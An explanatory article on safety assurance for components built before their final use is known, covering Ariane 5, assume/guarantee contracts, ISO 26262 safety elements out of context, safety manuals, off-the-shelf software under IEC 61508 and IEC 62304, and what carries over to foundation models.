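# Assuring components whose final use is unknown, and what carries over to foundation models

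## Why a component is not safe or unsafe by itself

Out-of-context assurance means building a safety argument for a component before anyone knows which product it will go into. It is needed because a company that designs a microcontroller, an operating system or a glucose sensor sells it to many buyers, and finishes the design long before most of them start theirs. Safety engineering, however, developed around whole products. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, trace the discipline to about 1950 and to the risks of space flight and some military equipment. Safety engineers begin with a particular machine in a particular place and work out who could get hurt.

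### Terms

A hospital syringe pump, which pushes a drug into a patient at a set rate, can illustrate most of the vocabulary. A *component* is any part that goes into the pump, such as a motor, a chip or a piece of software. The *supplier* makes the component. The *integrator* builds it into the pump and is responsible for the pump's safety. The *system* is the pump in use, together with the drug, the nurse, the patient and the ward, although in everyday speech the word often means the machine alone. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) point out in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that safety only makes sense when the surroundings are considered, because that is where the harm happens.

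A *hazard* is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm, such as a pump delivering a drug at the wrong rate. A sticking valve is a fault, and whether it produces a hazard depends on what else the pump contains. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the usual chain: a fault leads to an error, meaning a wrong value or state inside the system, and an uncorrected error can lead to a failure, in which the system departs from its specified or expected behaviour.

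An *integrity level* states how much rigour is required, based on how bad a failure would be. It is abbreviated as SIL in general industrial standards, ASIL in car standards and DAL in aviation standards. Software that controls the pump's dose needs a higher level than software that dims its screen, so its developers have to produce more and deeper evidence that it works. A chip supplier who does not know which job the chip will do cannot work out the level from the consequences of failure.

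A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction* (Kelly, 2001) lists its four elements as objectives, argument, evidence and context. For the pump, one objective might be that no single fault can cause an overdose. Fault analyses and test results would be the evidence, and the context would include the drugs, the wards and the training of the staff. If the hospital sends the pump home with a patient, the evidence is unchanged but the context no longer holds, so someone has to review the argument. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2024) reports that the public inquiry into the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster called for operators to update their safety cases at regular intervals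 and after any major change of circumstances.

### The same robot in two places

McDermid and colleagues imagine the same humanoid robot working in a care home and in a factory. In the care home, it may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so its controls include a limit on the force it can apply and high-integrity software to control its movement. In the factory, the people at risk are probably the maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to disable the robot's autonomy before they start work and restore it from a safe distance. An engineer who inspected the robot without knowing where it would be used could not tell which controls it needed.

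Nancy Leveson's textbook *Engineering a Safer World* states that "Safety is a system property, not a component property" (passage reproduced in the blog post *System safety engineering*, 2014). She also writes in the abstract of a conference talk that software does not explode or release toxins, and does harm only through the physical processes it controls (Leveson, 2020). Aviation regulators work on the same principle. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a specific function in a specific aeroplane.

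Bloomfield and Rushby break the traditional process into eight steps, which show how much of the work depends on the surroundings:

1. describe the environment;
2. state what the system must do in it;
3. look for hazards;
4. write safety requirements to deal with them;
5. check that the requirements really do eliminate or reduce every hazard;
6. specify how the system will work;
7. build it and verify that it meets the specification and the safety requirements;
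8. assemble the overall case.

Steps 1 to 5 all need a known environment, and Bloomfield and Rushby trace all the failures in modern aircraft to step 5 and the work leading up to it. They say no accident to a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification (step 7). Their example is the Boeing 737 MCAS crashes, where the developers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty angle-of-attack sensor. The proportions may well differ in other industries, because civil aircraft software gets unusually rigorous verification.

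### The loss of Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5, a European space launcher, veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. Press reports at the time put the loss at half a billion dollars. The Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to a component that had worked well on an earlier rocket.

The component was the inertial reference system, a unit that measures the launcher's attitude and its movements in space. Ariane 5 carried two of them, one active and one on standby, with identical hardware and software. The design was practically the same as on Ariane 4. Part of the software aligned the unit before launch and calculated a value called the horizontal bias, which depended on the horizontal velocity that the unit sensed. On Ariane 4, this alignment routine kept running for a while after lift-off so that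 the crew could restart the countdown after a late hold without realigning the unit, which took 45 minutes or more. This feature was useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 was prepared for launch differently and didn't need it, but the project kept it for commonality with Ariane 4.

During each run, the software converted the horizontal bias from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which would cause an error if the value exceeded 32,767. The engineers knew about this type of error and had identified seven variables at risk. They had also limited the computer's workload to 80%, and they protected only four of the seven. They left the other three unprotected, including horizontal bias, because they reasoned that physical limits or a large margin would keep the values small.

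On Ariane 4 the values did stay small. Ariane 5 accelerates harder at the start and follows a different trajectory, so its horizontal velocity builds up five times as fast. About 37 seconds into the sequence the value grew too large, and the standby unit shut itself down, followed a fraction of a second later by the active unit. The main computer processed the active unit's last output, which was diagnostic data, as flight data and swung the engine nozzles hard over to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The launcher turned more than 20 degrees into the airflow, the boosters separated from the main stage and the self-destruct system fired.

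Neither unit was broken. The specification required the processor to stop after any such error. That rule makes sense for random hardware faults, where the other unit can take over, but it does not help when both units run the same software and receive the same inputs. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore call Ariane 5 a system failure, in which components that meet their requirements combine to produce a disaster.

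Several checks could have caught the problem. The Inquiry Board found that the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's requirements, so nobody tested the unit against it. The full-flight simulations used a software stand-in for the real units, partly because the units were already considered fully qualified. The Board saw "a definite risk" in treating separate qualification, or service on Ariane 4, as proof that the unit suited the new launcher. It also noted that the unit's specification did not state the limits on its use, and it wanted such a statement to be mandatory for every mission-critical device.

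Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Put it in the contract*, called the loss a "reuse specification error". In their view, the engineers' analysis was correct for Ariane 4, but the requirement that the horizontal bias fit in 16 bits was not passed on with the component, because it appeared in an obscure part of a document and nowhere in the code. They thought a precondition written into the code would probably have prevented the crash. The Board, however, found that the designers had never fully understood which values the variable could take after lift-off. Ken Garlington, who criticized the article, read it as a case for one programming method and one language, Eiffel, as the remedy; Jézéquel replied that its aims had been much more modest. Even with a written precondition, someone would have had to compare it with the new trajectory, which the partners had removed from the specification. Under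 the remedies listed in ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996), information about how equipment behaves, in normal operation and in failure, was to flow up to the people responsible for the whole launcher, and information about how the launcher would use the equipment was to flow down.

### Dividing the argument

Ariane 5 was an easy case in one respect, because the partners knew the new use and could have shared the data. For most general-purpose components, no such data exist when the supplier does the work. The supplier cannot analyze hazards without knowing the environment, which depends on the component's use. The integrator knows the environment but often cannot see inside the component, because the supplier keeps the design confidential or its development records are missing. As a result, problems are usually discovered late. *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (2008)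 describes manufacturers who import whole subsystems from suppliers and find the design errors only when they put them together.

The common solution is to divide the safety argument between the supplier and the integrator. The supplier proves that the component does G if assumptions A hold. The integrator proves that A holds in the product and that G is enough to keep the product safe. Suppose a chip supplier shows that its chip will detect a memory fault within ten milliseconds, provided that the voltage stays within a stated range and the surrounding software reads an error flag. A pump maker using the chip then has to show that its power supply keeps to the range, that its software reads the flag, and that ten milliseconds is soon enough to prevent an overdose. In the car industry, suppliers follow a standard procedure for guessing such requirements in advance.

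Computer scientists call the pair (A, G) a contract. In the standard definition, which *Pacti* (2023) sets out, a component M is the set of all behaviours that an observer could see from it, and a property is the set of behaviours that meet some criterion. M fulfils the contract if its behaviour satisfies G in every environment that satisfies A, or in symbols

M ∩ A ⊆ G.

Let E be the real environment inside the product and S the safety requirement on the product. The integrator has to show that E ⊆ A and that G ∩ E ⊆ S. Together with the supplier's proof, this gives M ∩ E ⊆ S, so the component stays within the safety requirement in that product. On Ariane 5, E ⊆ A was false. In such a case the supplier's statement can still be true, but the integrator can't infer from it what the component will do.

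McGeorge and Glomsrud recommend a separate argument for each connection, showing that one part's guarantees satisfy the next part's assumptions. An integrator who replaces a part then needs to rework only the argument for the new part and its connections. Kelly adds that even where the claims fit, the background of the two arguments must agree, so a software argument based on one pattern of operation cannot support a system argument based on another.

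To support a safety claim, the contract must also cover failures. Rushby (2001), in *Modular Certification*, gives the example of a thrust reverser that uses data from an engine controller. To certify the reverser, engineers need to know what the controller may do after it fails, and the reverser must still act safely when the data stop or become corrupt. Rushby therefore divides assumptions and guarantees into normal and abnormal ones.

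His other example, the tyres on Concorde, is a harder case for the whole approach. The designers could specify the tyres' strength, heat resistance and grip on a wet runway, but none of those properties covers a burst tyre throwing debris through the wing into a fuel tank. The same tyre might pose no such hazard on another aircraft, and the only way to find out is to examine it on that aircraft. Rushby concludes that separate certification in its most general form is infeasible, but he defends a narrower version for software functions that share a computer.

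### Foundation models as components

A foundation model, called a "general-purpose AI model" in EU law, is a large AI model trained on broad data and built into many different products. The same model may summarise records in a hospital, write code in a bank and answer customers for an airline. The company that trains it, usually called the provider, has the same role as the chip supplier, and each firm that builds a product on it is an integrator.

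Bloomfield and Rushby argue that because providers intend foundation models for a wide range of applications, the developers of each application are responsible for steps 1 to 5 of the safety process. They argue that the useful question is which general claims about a model would help those developers most. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) makes a similar point about security, that the same assumptions about how a pre-trained model was made can have different consequences in two products. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes the integrator's position through an illustrative firm, RobotCorp, whose coding agent runs on Google's Gemini 2.5. RobotCorp assures its own configured instance, including its permissions and the software around it, and lists the model as supplied among the things its case relies on but does not assure.

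Bloomfield and Rushby also stress that steps 6 and 7 depend on knowing how a mechanism works, which nobody knows in much detail for a learned model. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can usefully judge such a model without a particular use in mind. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes applying the contract form directly, with explicit assumptions and guarantees for each part of a system that contains a foundation model. A firm that replaced the model would then have to redo only the contracts and evidence that the change affects. This proposal is a research agenda, and it depends on somebody being able to write down the model's assumptions and guarantees.

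## Car parts developed on assumed requirements

Suppliers of car parts routinely write down assumptions and guarantees for products they have never seen, under ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles. The standard covers harm caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, such as a steering motor that turns by itself. It does not cover nominal performance, which is how well a system works when nothing is broken, so it excludes a camera that works as designed but produces poor images in fog.

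An ISO 26262 project normally starts from an *item*, such as a particular car's braking or steering, and engineers derive the safety requirements from its hazards. A company that makes chips or basic software for many cars can't start there, so it develops a *safety element out of context* (SEooC). ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German electrical and electronics manufacturers' association, defines this as a stand-alone element that carries out assumed safety functions and is meant for use in different systems. It may be a complete system or a single hardware or software component. Microcontrollers and communication software are typical examples, and certifiers have accepted a version of Linux as an SEooC. A separate specification, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2023), covers existing complex software that wasn't developed to ISO 26262.

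No EU or UN vehicle regulation requires compliance with ISO 26262. But ZVEI advises its members to treat compliance as necessary, because most contracts with electronics suppliers require it and a German carmaker sued over an accident has to show that it worked to the state of the art.

Clause 9 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2018 edition) describes the SEooC procedure and works through three examples: a system, a hardware component and a software component. Part 10 contains only explanation and advice, and where it conflicts with another part of the standard, the other part applies.

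### The procedure

The supplier carries out the first four steps and the integrator the last three:

1. define what belongs to the element and what lies outside it;
2. assume safety requirements for the element, an ASIL, and the surroundings in which it will work;
3. develop and verify the element with the rigour that the ASIL demands;
4. write the assumptions and limits into a safety manual;
5. compare the assumed requirements with the real requirements of the product;
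6. check that every applicable assumption of use holds;
7. deal with any mismatch.

The boundary in step 1 determines which faults the supplier has to analyse. If a microcontroller supplier includes the processor, the memory and the internal monitoring circuits but leaves out the voltage regulator, the integrator has to deal with regulator faults, and the supplier has to assume something about the voltage.

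ASILs run from A, the lowest, to D. In an ordinary project, engineers work out the level from how badly a malfunction could injure people, how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction matters, and how well the driver could keep control. A chip supplier doesn't have this information, so it picks a level it expects its customers to need. The chipmaker Freescale writes that its product definition phase now includes assumptions about the system around the chip.

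In this procedure, the supplier's guarantees are called assumed requirements, and the conditions the integrator must meet are called assumptions of use.

Some suppliers guarantee very little. ZVEI uses the term "silent software" for software that has no safety function but does not disturb the memory of other software, and "implicitly safe" for silent software that also meets stated timing properties. An integrator can run such software on the same computer as a safety function if the conditions in the safety manual hold.

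Suppliers also discover new assumptions during step 3. ZVEI's guideline illustrates this with the software for a steering column lock, which must engage only when the car is stationary. The analysts take each part of the software and ask what would happen if its output were too high, too low, too late or missing. They find that the lock can engage while the car is moving if the part that processes the speed signal wrongly reports zero. They therefore make the software pass on a speed of zero only after a sequence counter and a checksum have confirmed the message. But the speed signal comes over the network from another computer, which the lock software can't control, so the analysts ask the engineers responsible for the whole system to provide the signal at ASIL D. A supplier writing the same software for unknown cars would have to turn that request into an assumption of use.

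### What a safety manual contains

The safety manual tells the integrator what the supplier assumed, how to integrate the element and which checks remain to be done. Microchip, another chipmaker, publishes a manual for a device that handles clock signals, the regular pulses that keep digital circuits in step. The hardware conditions are in Microchip's *System-level Hardware Safety Requirements*:

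- AoU-09: "All supplies should have proper bypass caps." These are small capacitors that smooth the voltage at the chip's power pins.
- AoU-10: clock signals "should be properly terminated according to their signal format", because a badly terminated line reflects the signal and distorts it.
- AoU-11: the integrator should connect the chip to a processor that reads its status, as far as the application needs it.

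Microchip's *System-level Software Safety Requirements* adds AoU-13, under which the integrator's code monitors the status registers "to detect and act upon fault conditions and return to a safe state". Microchip warns that it may not be able to supply all the software it describes.

Most of this is ordinary good practice for circuit designers, and the wording leaves room for dispute. AoU-09 gives no capacitor values. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* defines "should" as a recommendation and "shall" as a binding duty, so an integrator who left the capacitors out could claim to have departed only from a recommendation. But under the same list, the integrator "shall" verify and fulfil all assumptions of use.

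A manual also gives the part's mission profile, which describes the life the supplier expects the part to have. Microchip's *Mission Profile* gives a lifetime of 15 years with 130,000 hours of active operation, which is nearly every hour of those years, and limits the supply voltage to between 1.71 and 1.89 volts. Microchip wrote the manual mainly for ASIL B but expects that some integrators can reach a higher level by using only some of the features.

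STMicroelectronics' *Safety application guide for SPC564Axx/RPC564Axx family* assumes that its microcontrollers will have a lifetime of 20 years but only 12,000 operating hours. That is about 1.6 hours a day, which is reasonable for a private car. A taxi on the road for 12 hours a day would use up those hours in less than three years, so the 20-year figure alone would mislead a taxi maker.

Texas Instruments calculates failure rates for the neutron exposure at sea level in New York City. Neutrons from cosmic rays can flip bits in a chip's memory and are more common at high altitude, so an integrator whose cars will be driven in the mountains needs a higher failure rate. Texas Instruments also assumes by default that half of the transient faults in memory and digital logic are harmless.

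These details matter because hardware suppliers deliver numbers as well as arguments. The numbers come from a failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis (FMEDA), which lists the ways a chip can fail, how often each failure occurs and what share of the failures the safety mechanisms catch. Engineers measure the rate in FIT, or failures per billion hours of operation. If dangerous faults occur at a rate λ and the safety mechanisms catch a share c of them, then the rate of uncaught faults is

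λ(1 − c).

Suppose λ is 100 FIT and the supplier claims 99% coverage, part of which comes from a monitoring circuit that the integrator is supposed to add. The uncaught rate is then 1 FIT. If the integrator leaves out the circuit and coverage drops to 90%, the rate rises to 10 FIT, although the chip is unchanged. ZVEI points out that software has no comparable figure, because it does not wear out and a software fault either leads to the violation of a safety requirement or does not.

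A safety manual does not prove that the supplier used an ASIL process throughout. Microchip's *Integration into a Safety-related System* describes a group of devices as "safety ready". The company provides an FMEDA and a safety manual for these devices but developed them under a "quality-managed process", which in the car industry usually means a well-defined process without an ASIL.

### Integration

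According to ZVEI, the integrator must verify that the assumed requirements match the product's real safety requirements, make sure the assumptions of use hold, cover any requirement the element cannot fulfil, and follow the instructions in the manual or justify each departure from them. ZVEI warns that companies can easily overlook this work when they decide to buy an SEooC.

If the supplier's assumptions do not match the actual car, the integrator can add a safety measure outside the element or reject the element. The integrator can also ask the supplier to change the element, but the supplier then has to repeat any verification the change affects. Changing the element is more realistic for software than for a chip already in mass production.

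Freescale's *MC33907_8 Safety Manual* explains that the integrator cannot simply skip a condition, because the supplier's safety analysis treated each prescribed measure as already in place. If a condition is unmet, Microchip requires integrators to show that an alternative is similarly effective, or that the issue is irrelevant, for example because the product does not use the part of the chip concerned. If they can do neither, they must estimate how much the failure rate rises and how far the fault metrics fall. Otherwise, Microchip does not consider its FMEDA valid for the product.

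### A steering motor as an example

The following example shows both sides of the procedure. Its numbers are invented, except for the process safety time of ten milliseconds, which STMicroelectronics assumes in its guide. Process safety time is the time available to react to a fault before it can cause a hazard. Microchip instead leaves the corresponding time for its clock device to the system designer.

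A supplier develops a microcontroller for controlling electric motors. It assumes that customers will need ASIL D and that the chip must switch off its outputs within ten milliseconds of a fault that could corrupt them. It also assumes that the product will be safe when the outputs are off. Because a chip whose clock has stopped may be unable to report its own failure, the supplier assumes that the integrator will add an external watchdog, a separate circuit that cuts power to the motor when it stops receiving a regular signal from the chip.

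The integrator makes power steering for a car with a mechanical steering column. The worst hazard is that the motor turns the wheels against the driver's intention, and the hazard analysis gives it ASIL D. Tests on the car show that the motor has to lose its force within 30 milliseconds of the fault. The integrator then compares the two sets of statements:

| Supplier's assumption | Power steering design | Result |
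|---|---|---|
| ASIL D | ASIL D | matches |
| Outputs off within 10 ms | 10 ms for the chip, 2 ms for the power switch and 8 ms for the motor to lose its force, 20 ms in total; limit 30 ms | matches |
| Product is safe with outputs off | Steering becomes heavy, but the driver can still steer | holds |
| Supply voltage within the stated range | Regulator keeps it within range | holds |
| External watchdog | None; the designers relied on the watchdog inside the chip | fails |

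The missing watchdog matters because the internal one runs on the chip's own clock. If the clock stops, the processor and its watchdog both freeze, and the last command to the motor may remain at the output. The integrator therefore adds an external circuit that waits 12 milliseconds for the signal, which brings the total to 12 + 2 + 8 = 22 milliseconds, within the limit. A cheaper circuit that waits 25 milliseconds would bring the total to 35, over the limit. The integrator also has to show that the new circuit is reliable enough for its job and that a single power supply fault cannot disable both the chip and the watchdog.

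Suppose another company wants the same chip for a car with steer-by-wire, in which no mechanical column connects the steering wheel to the road wheels. Turning the outputs off is no longer safe, because the driver then cannot steer. A watchdog doesn't help, since it only switches the motor off. The company needs either a different chip or a second, independent steering channel that keeps working when the first goes silent. STMicroelectronics similarly limits its guide to uses that need the microcontroller to fall silent or indicate a fault when it fails.

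### Unneeded functions

An element written for many customers contains functions that a particular customer does not need. For example, a communication package may support four network protocols when the car uses only one. According to ZVEI, the supplier sees the other three as wanted functions, developed and verified to the stated ASIL, while the integrator sees them as code that has no matching requirement and might run by mistake.

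The supplier's verification shows that a function works correctly when software calls it, but not that calling it is safe in a particular car. For example, the alignment routine that led to the loss of Ariane 5 worked as specified but was unsafe to run on that rocket.

Under Part 6 of ISO 26262, an integrator may leave unneeded functions in the software if it can assure that they stay deactivated. ZVEI suggests several ways to do this. The application can call only the interface functions it needs and check the parameters it passes to them. Engineers can monitor the order in which the program executes, and can measure coverage during tests to confirm that only the intended interface functions are used. They can also let the compiler remove functions that nothing calls, but they then rely on the compiler. ISO 26262 has separate rules on confidence in such tools.

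Deleting the unneeded code, which ZVEI notes that aviation projects need to do, creates a special version for one customer. That version loses the benefit of the common version's qualification and use across many projects. ZVEI therefore expects the integrator to argue that it knows about the extra functions and that the common version has more benefits than a custom one.

### Whether generic analysis is worth the effort

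Safety researchers McDermid and colleagues doubt that analysing a component before its use is known saves work. One of them advised a project on a flat electric motor for cars. A carmaker might install one motor at each wheel, or one on the rear axle and one at each front wheel. It might also drive only the rear wheels, with one motor on the axle or one at each wheel. The researchers report that covering these layouts was more complex than analysing one actual design.

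A motor supplier can't describe the danger of a power loss without knowing the car's layout. If the only motor sits on the rear axle and loses power, the car slows down. If a motor at one rear wheel loses power while the other keeps pushing, the car may pull to one side. The supplier therefore has to analyse every layout or leave the question to the integrator. A microcontroller supplier can avoid much of this by stating its requirements at the pins of the chip. A requirement such as "outputs off within ten milliseconds" means the same thing in any car, although the integrator still has to work out whether it is safe.

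The case for reuse rests on the number of customers. Texas Instruments' *Safety Element Out of Context* (2023) calls the approach an efficient use of resources, and Freescale explains that chipmakers develop microcontrollers as standard products for many applications in several industries. A simple calculation shows how this fits with the objection. Let F be the cost of the supplier's generic analysis, k the cost to each integrator of checking the assumptions, and d the cost of analysing the part from scratch for one product. For n products, reuse is cheaper if

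F + nk < nd, or n > F/(d − k), provided that k is less than d.

McDermid and colleagues in effect report that F was greater than d for the motor, so the approach is not worthwhile for a single customer. A supplier can recover a much larger F on a microcontroller that goes into hundreds of products. But if checking the assumptions costs as much as a fresh analysis, the approach saves nothing, however many customers there are. McDermid and colleagues describe a single project and give no costs, so their example does not show whether the approach is worthwhile for most car parts.

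The supply chain causes other difficulties. A chipmaker may sell to a software company, which sells to a maker of steering systems, which sells to a carmaker. A condition written by the chipmaker then reaches the carmaker only if both companies in between pass it on. In *Safety Element out of Context*, Schneider, Brandstaetter and colleagues (2012) studied how companies in such a chain divide safety work when nobody knows the final product. They found that requirements based on assumptions are inherently ambiguous, which makes it hard to decide who is responsible for what. They proposed extensions to the procedure and evaluated them on generic driver software for electric motors, which is suitable for power steering, among other uses.

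The checks can also become a formality. *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2025), a presentation by the British engineering consultancy HORIBA MIRA, reports "tick box" mentalities among people applying ISO 26262, although the standard specifies what they need to do and not necessarily how. It adds that people use the term ASIL too readily without its proper context, but it gives no data on how common these habits are. They would be especially harmful for an SEooC, because the supplier's advertised ASIL means little until somebody has compared the assumptions with the car.

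### The third edition

ISO is preparing a third edition of the standard. According to ISO's records, 12-week ballots start on 14 October 2026 for the drafts of *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026), which covers supporting processes such as change management and the qualification of software components, and *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2026). The ballots would therefore run until early January 2027.

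When work on the edition was just starting, HORIBA MIRA considered publication in late 2027 likely. The training company Omnex predicted the second quarter of 2028 in its *Automotive Standards Update* (2026). Omnex also expected the draft ballot in the last quarter of 2027, a year later than the date in ISO's records, so its publication date may be too late as well.

ISO's public summaries do not show whether the draft changes the SEooC procedure. The summary of Part 10 repeats the scope of the 2018 edition, so the guidance remains informative rather than mandatory. The summary also keeps an exemption for systems and components already in production or under development when the new edition appears, so a supplier would not have to redo an existing SEooC just because the new edition was published.

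Changes elsewhere in the standard may still affect SEooCs. Part 3 will be renamed from "Concept phase" to "Product development at the item level", according to *Road vehicles*, a project record from DIN, the German standards body. HORIBA MIRA explains that ISO 26262's definition of an item was based on separate systems such as braking and steering, whereas newer cars run many functions on a few central computers. A software element on such a computer might serve several items at once, each with its own requirements to compare with the assumed ones. In *What to Expect With Version 3 of ISO 26262*, UL Solutions also expected the new edition to adapt Part 6, on software, to machine learning and to give guidance on handling training data.

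## Off-the-shelf software and software of unknown origin

The supplier of an SEooC at least knows that its customers build safety systems. Many products also contain software from companies that had no such customers in mind, such as operating systems, databases, graphics libraries and the programs inside ordinary industrial sensors. Commercial off-the-shelf software (COTS) is software that a company buys as is. Software of unknown provenance, or of uncertain pedigree (SOUP), is software that nobody can show was developed to a safety standard. The two categories overlap, but some COTS products come with full development records, and some SOUP is a company's own old code whose records are missing.

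In 2001 the UK Health and Safety Executive published two reports it had commissioned from Adelard, a London safety consultancy, on software of uncertain pedigree (SOUP). The consultants summarised the main ideas in a short paper (Bishop, Bloomfield and Froome, *Justifying the use of software of uncertain pedigree (SOUP)*). They thought SOUP could benefit safety as well as save money. When a product has many users, they report its faults and the developers correct them, so a small, stable, widely used program can become very reliable. But buyers usually can't look inside the software and have little design documentation. They also get functions they didn't ask for, which may interfere with the ones they need.

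### Limiting what depends on the software

Bishop and colleagues advise engineers to write the safety claims for the whole system before choosing the technology to meet them. The engineers then compare possible designs by asking what would happen in each if the SOUP failed. If something else in the design catches the failure, the safety case needs less evidence about the SOUP. Otherwise the engineers have to show that the failure is improbable enough. If that proves too difficult, they may decide that the design should contain no SOUP.

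The consultants' example is DUST-EXPERT, a program that advises industrial companies on handling explosive dusts. It had to meet SIL 2, which the consultants took to mean a dangerous answer at most once in 100 to 1,000 consultations. The program ran on Microsoft Windows, and its developers used a commercial version of the programming language Prolog and a Microsoft C++ compiler. Because people consult the program at a desk, a slow response or a crash endangers nobody. This made Windows acceptable in the safety case, since a user would notice a crash or a freeze.

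A wrong answer that looked normal was the more serious problem, and the developers built several defences against it:

- The program repeats the user's entries on the screen, which reveals data that the interface has corrupted.
- It calculates with ranges instead of single numbers, so an unstable calculation produces a visibly wide range.
- The developers checked the Prolog and C++ code by static analysis, which examines a program without running it, and by statistical tests of the finished program.

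A *wrapper* is a layer of code around a SOUP component that restricts which functions the rest of the system can call and checks their results. Suppose the maker of a syringe pump uses a purchased mathematics library to calculate flow rates. The wrapper could reject any input outside the range the maker has tested, compare each result with a rough calculation of its own, and stop the pump if the two differ by more than 5%. The wrapper would not catch smaller errors, so the maker has to show that they are harmless.

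A wrapper also controls only what passes through it. If the library and the rest of the pump's software share memory, a fault in the library can overwrite the dose setting directly. Engineers can prevent this by isolating the library, for example on a separate processor. They can also add a safeguard outside the computer, such as an interlock that cuts the power.

### Tests, history and source code

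Bishop and colleagues recommend an "evidence profile" for each SOUP component that a company uses regularly. The profile is a file of test results, analyses, experience from earlier uses and any certificates. They call tests and field experience *black-box* evidence, because neither requires knowledge of the code. *White-box* evidence comes from examining the code or the design. They think black-box evidence is often enough, but that source code analysis may be essential at the higher integrity levels.

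The profile has to stay current, because a new version may introduce faults. Bishop and colleagues suggest that companies settle on a small number of SOUP products, obtain the suppliers' fault histories, and try new versions in less critical applications first.

White-box evidence can take a lot of work to gather. *Integrity Static Analysis of COTS/SOUP* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2003) examined the software of an industrial control system that had been in service for more than ten years and was about to be used in a new safety application. The software contained over 100,000 lines of C and 20,000 lines of assembler. Some modules had run for many thousands of hours at many sites, while others had changed recently and had almost no operating history.

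The analysts had no formal specification to check the code against, and writing one would have taken too long. They looked instead for things that are wrong in any program: "whatever it is meant to do, it should not do this". One group of checks covered risky uses of the C language, such as reading a variable before the program assigns it a value. The other covered hidden ways one part of the software could disturb another. For example, a miscalculated memory address can let an unimportant routine overwrite data that a critical one needs, or a routine can claim a shared resource and never release it.

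The analysts used three commercial tools for the C code and simple text-searching scripts for the assembler. The tools flagged about 100 possible problems per thousand lines. The analysts inspected these by hand and passed about ten per thousand lines to experts on the product, who accepted about one of those ten as genuine. The work took roughly three person-days per thousand lines.

None of the tools worked as well as the analysts had hoped. One could not process the larger part of the C code. On the smaller part, it could determine whether a possible run-time error was real in only half of the cases, although its maker reported 85–95% on large programs. Every tool missed some faults of the kinds it was designed to find.

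The static analysis was one part of a larger programme, which also included stress tests and a review of the system's operating history. The table gives each source's share of all the faults found, in per cent:

| Source | Major or critical safety faults | Minor safety faults | Violations of good practice | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | 0 | 9.5 | 46.1 | 55.6 |
| Other analysis and tests | 2.4 | 10.0 | 5.9 | 18.3 |
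| Field experience | 14.9 | 11.2 | 0 | 26.1 |

Static analysis found more than half of the faults but none of the major ones, partly because it came last, after the developers had corrected the faults users had reported. But an analysis of code structure would have detected only a few of those faults, since most concerned timing, communication between processors, or software that no longer matched new hardware. Static analysis and field experience therefore complement each other, at least on this system. A buyer without the source code would have had to find almost a third of the minor safety faults in some other way.

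Bishop and colleagues concluded that the remaining faults would rarely matter. On optimistic assumptions, they estimated a worst-case average of about 100,000 hours between dangerous failures, the target for the new application. The estimate relied on at least three million hours of past operation, and they warned that it could be too high if the software had undergone major upgrades.

### Three routes in IEC 61508

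IEC 61508 is the general industrial standard for functional safety. Part 3, on software, provides three routes for accepting an existing software element:

- **Route 1, compliant development:** the supplier developed the element to the standard.
- **Route 2, proven in use:** the element has a long enough and good enough operating history.
- **Route 3, assessment of non-compliant development:** somebody examines the element afterwards and supplies the evidence that is missing.

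The assessment scheme CASS (2024) publishes an assessor's checklist for these routes. If the element has a certificate, the assessor checks that it covers the release, hardware and development tools that the project uses. A certificate may exclude part of the product, such as its network software.

Under Route 2, the integrator needs auditable records of how many copies of the element are in use and what faults have been found in them. The element must have been under change control for the whole period, and its new operating profile must be similar to the old one. The integrator must also calculate a failure probability, with a confidence level, and compare it with the figure for the required SIL.

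CASS describes Route 3 as the option for software without enough operating hours for Route 2. The integrator writes a specification of what the element must do in the new application, as rigorous as for newly developed software of the same integrity. The element also needs a sufficiently precise design specification, and reviews and tests must cover all of its code. The integrator then identifies the credible ways the element could fail and provides a defence against each. Unneeded functions can stay if the integrator disables or isolates them, or shows by extensive testing that they do not interfere.

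Every existing element also needs a safety manual that lists known defects and the skills the integrator must have, in addition to the usual assumptions. A typical SOUP supplier has never written one, but the integrator may produce the supporting evidence itself. If nobody can produce any evidence, the element is not allowed in a safety-related system.

Carmakers have had a comparable procedure since January 2024, when ISO published ISO/PAS 8926 for existing software that was not developed to ISO 26262. Engineers classify the software and analyse the impact of using it. For Class II software, they must also evaluate whether it is suitable and verify how the car uses it. Unlike an SEooC supplier, they judge the software against the design of the product it will go into. They must show that it provides the necessary safety functions and that its structure, interfaces and use of resources fit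 that design.

### Medical devices

IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, gives the device maker nearly all the work of assuring software of unknown provenance (SOUP). *Extending SOUP to ML Models When Designing Certified Medical Systems* (Stirbu, Granlund and colleagues, 2021) lists the clauses that apply. The maker must specify what each SOUP item has to do, how well, and what hardware it needs. It must also plan how to integrate and test the item and manage the risks, and keep a register of the SOUP in the product, with versions. It must then keep reviewing the defects that the SOUP's supplier publishes and assess the risk of every change.

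Suppose the syringe pump uses a free communications library to send alarms to a nurse's station. The pump maker records version 4.2 in its register and specifies that an alarm must arrive within two seconds. According to the library's public defect list, version 4.2 can lose a message when the network is busy. The maker therefore designs the pump to repeat each alarm until the station confirms it, and to sound its own buzzer if no confirmation arrives. When version 4.3 is released with a fix, the maker has to assess the new version before installing it.

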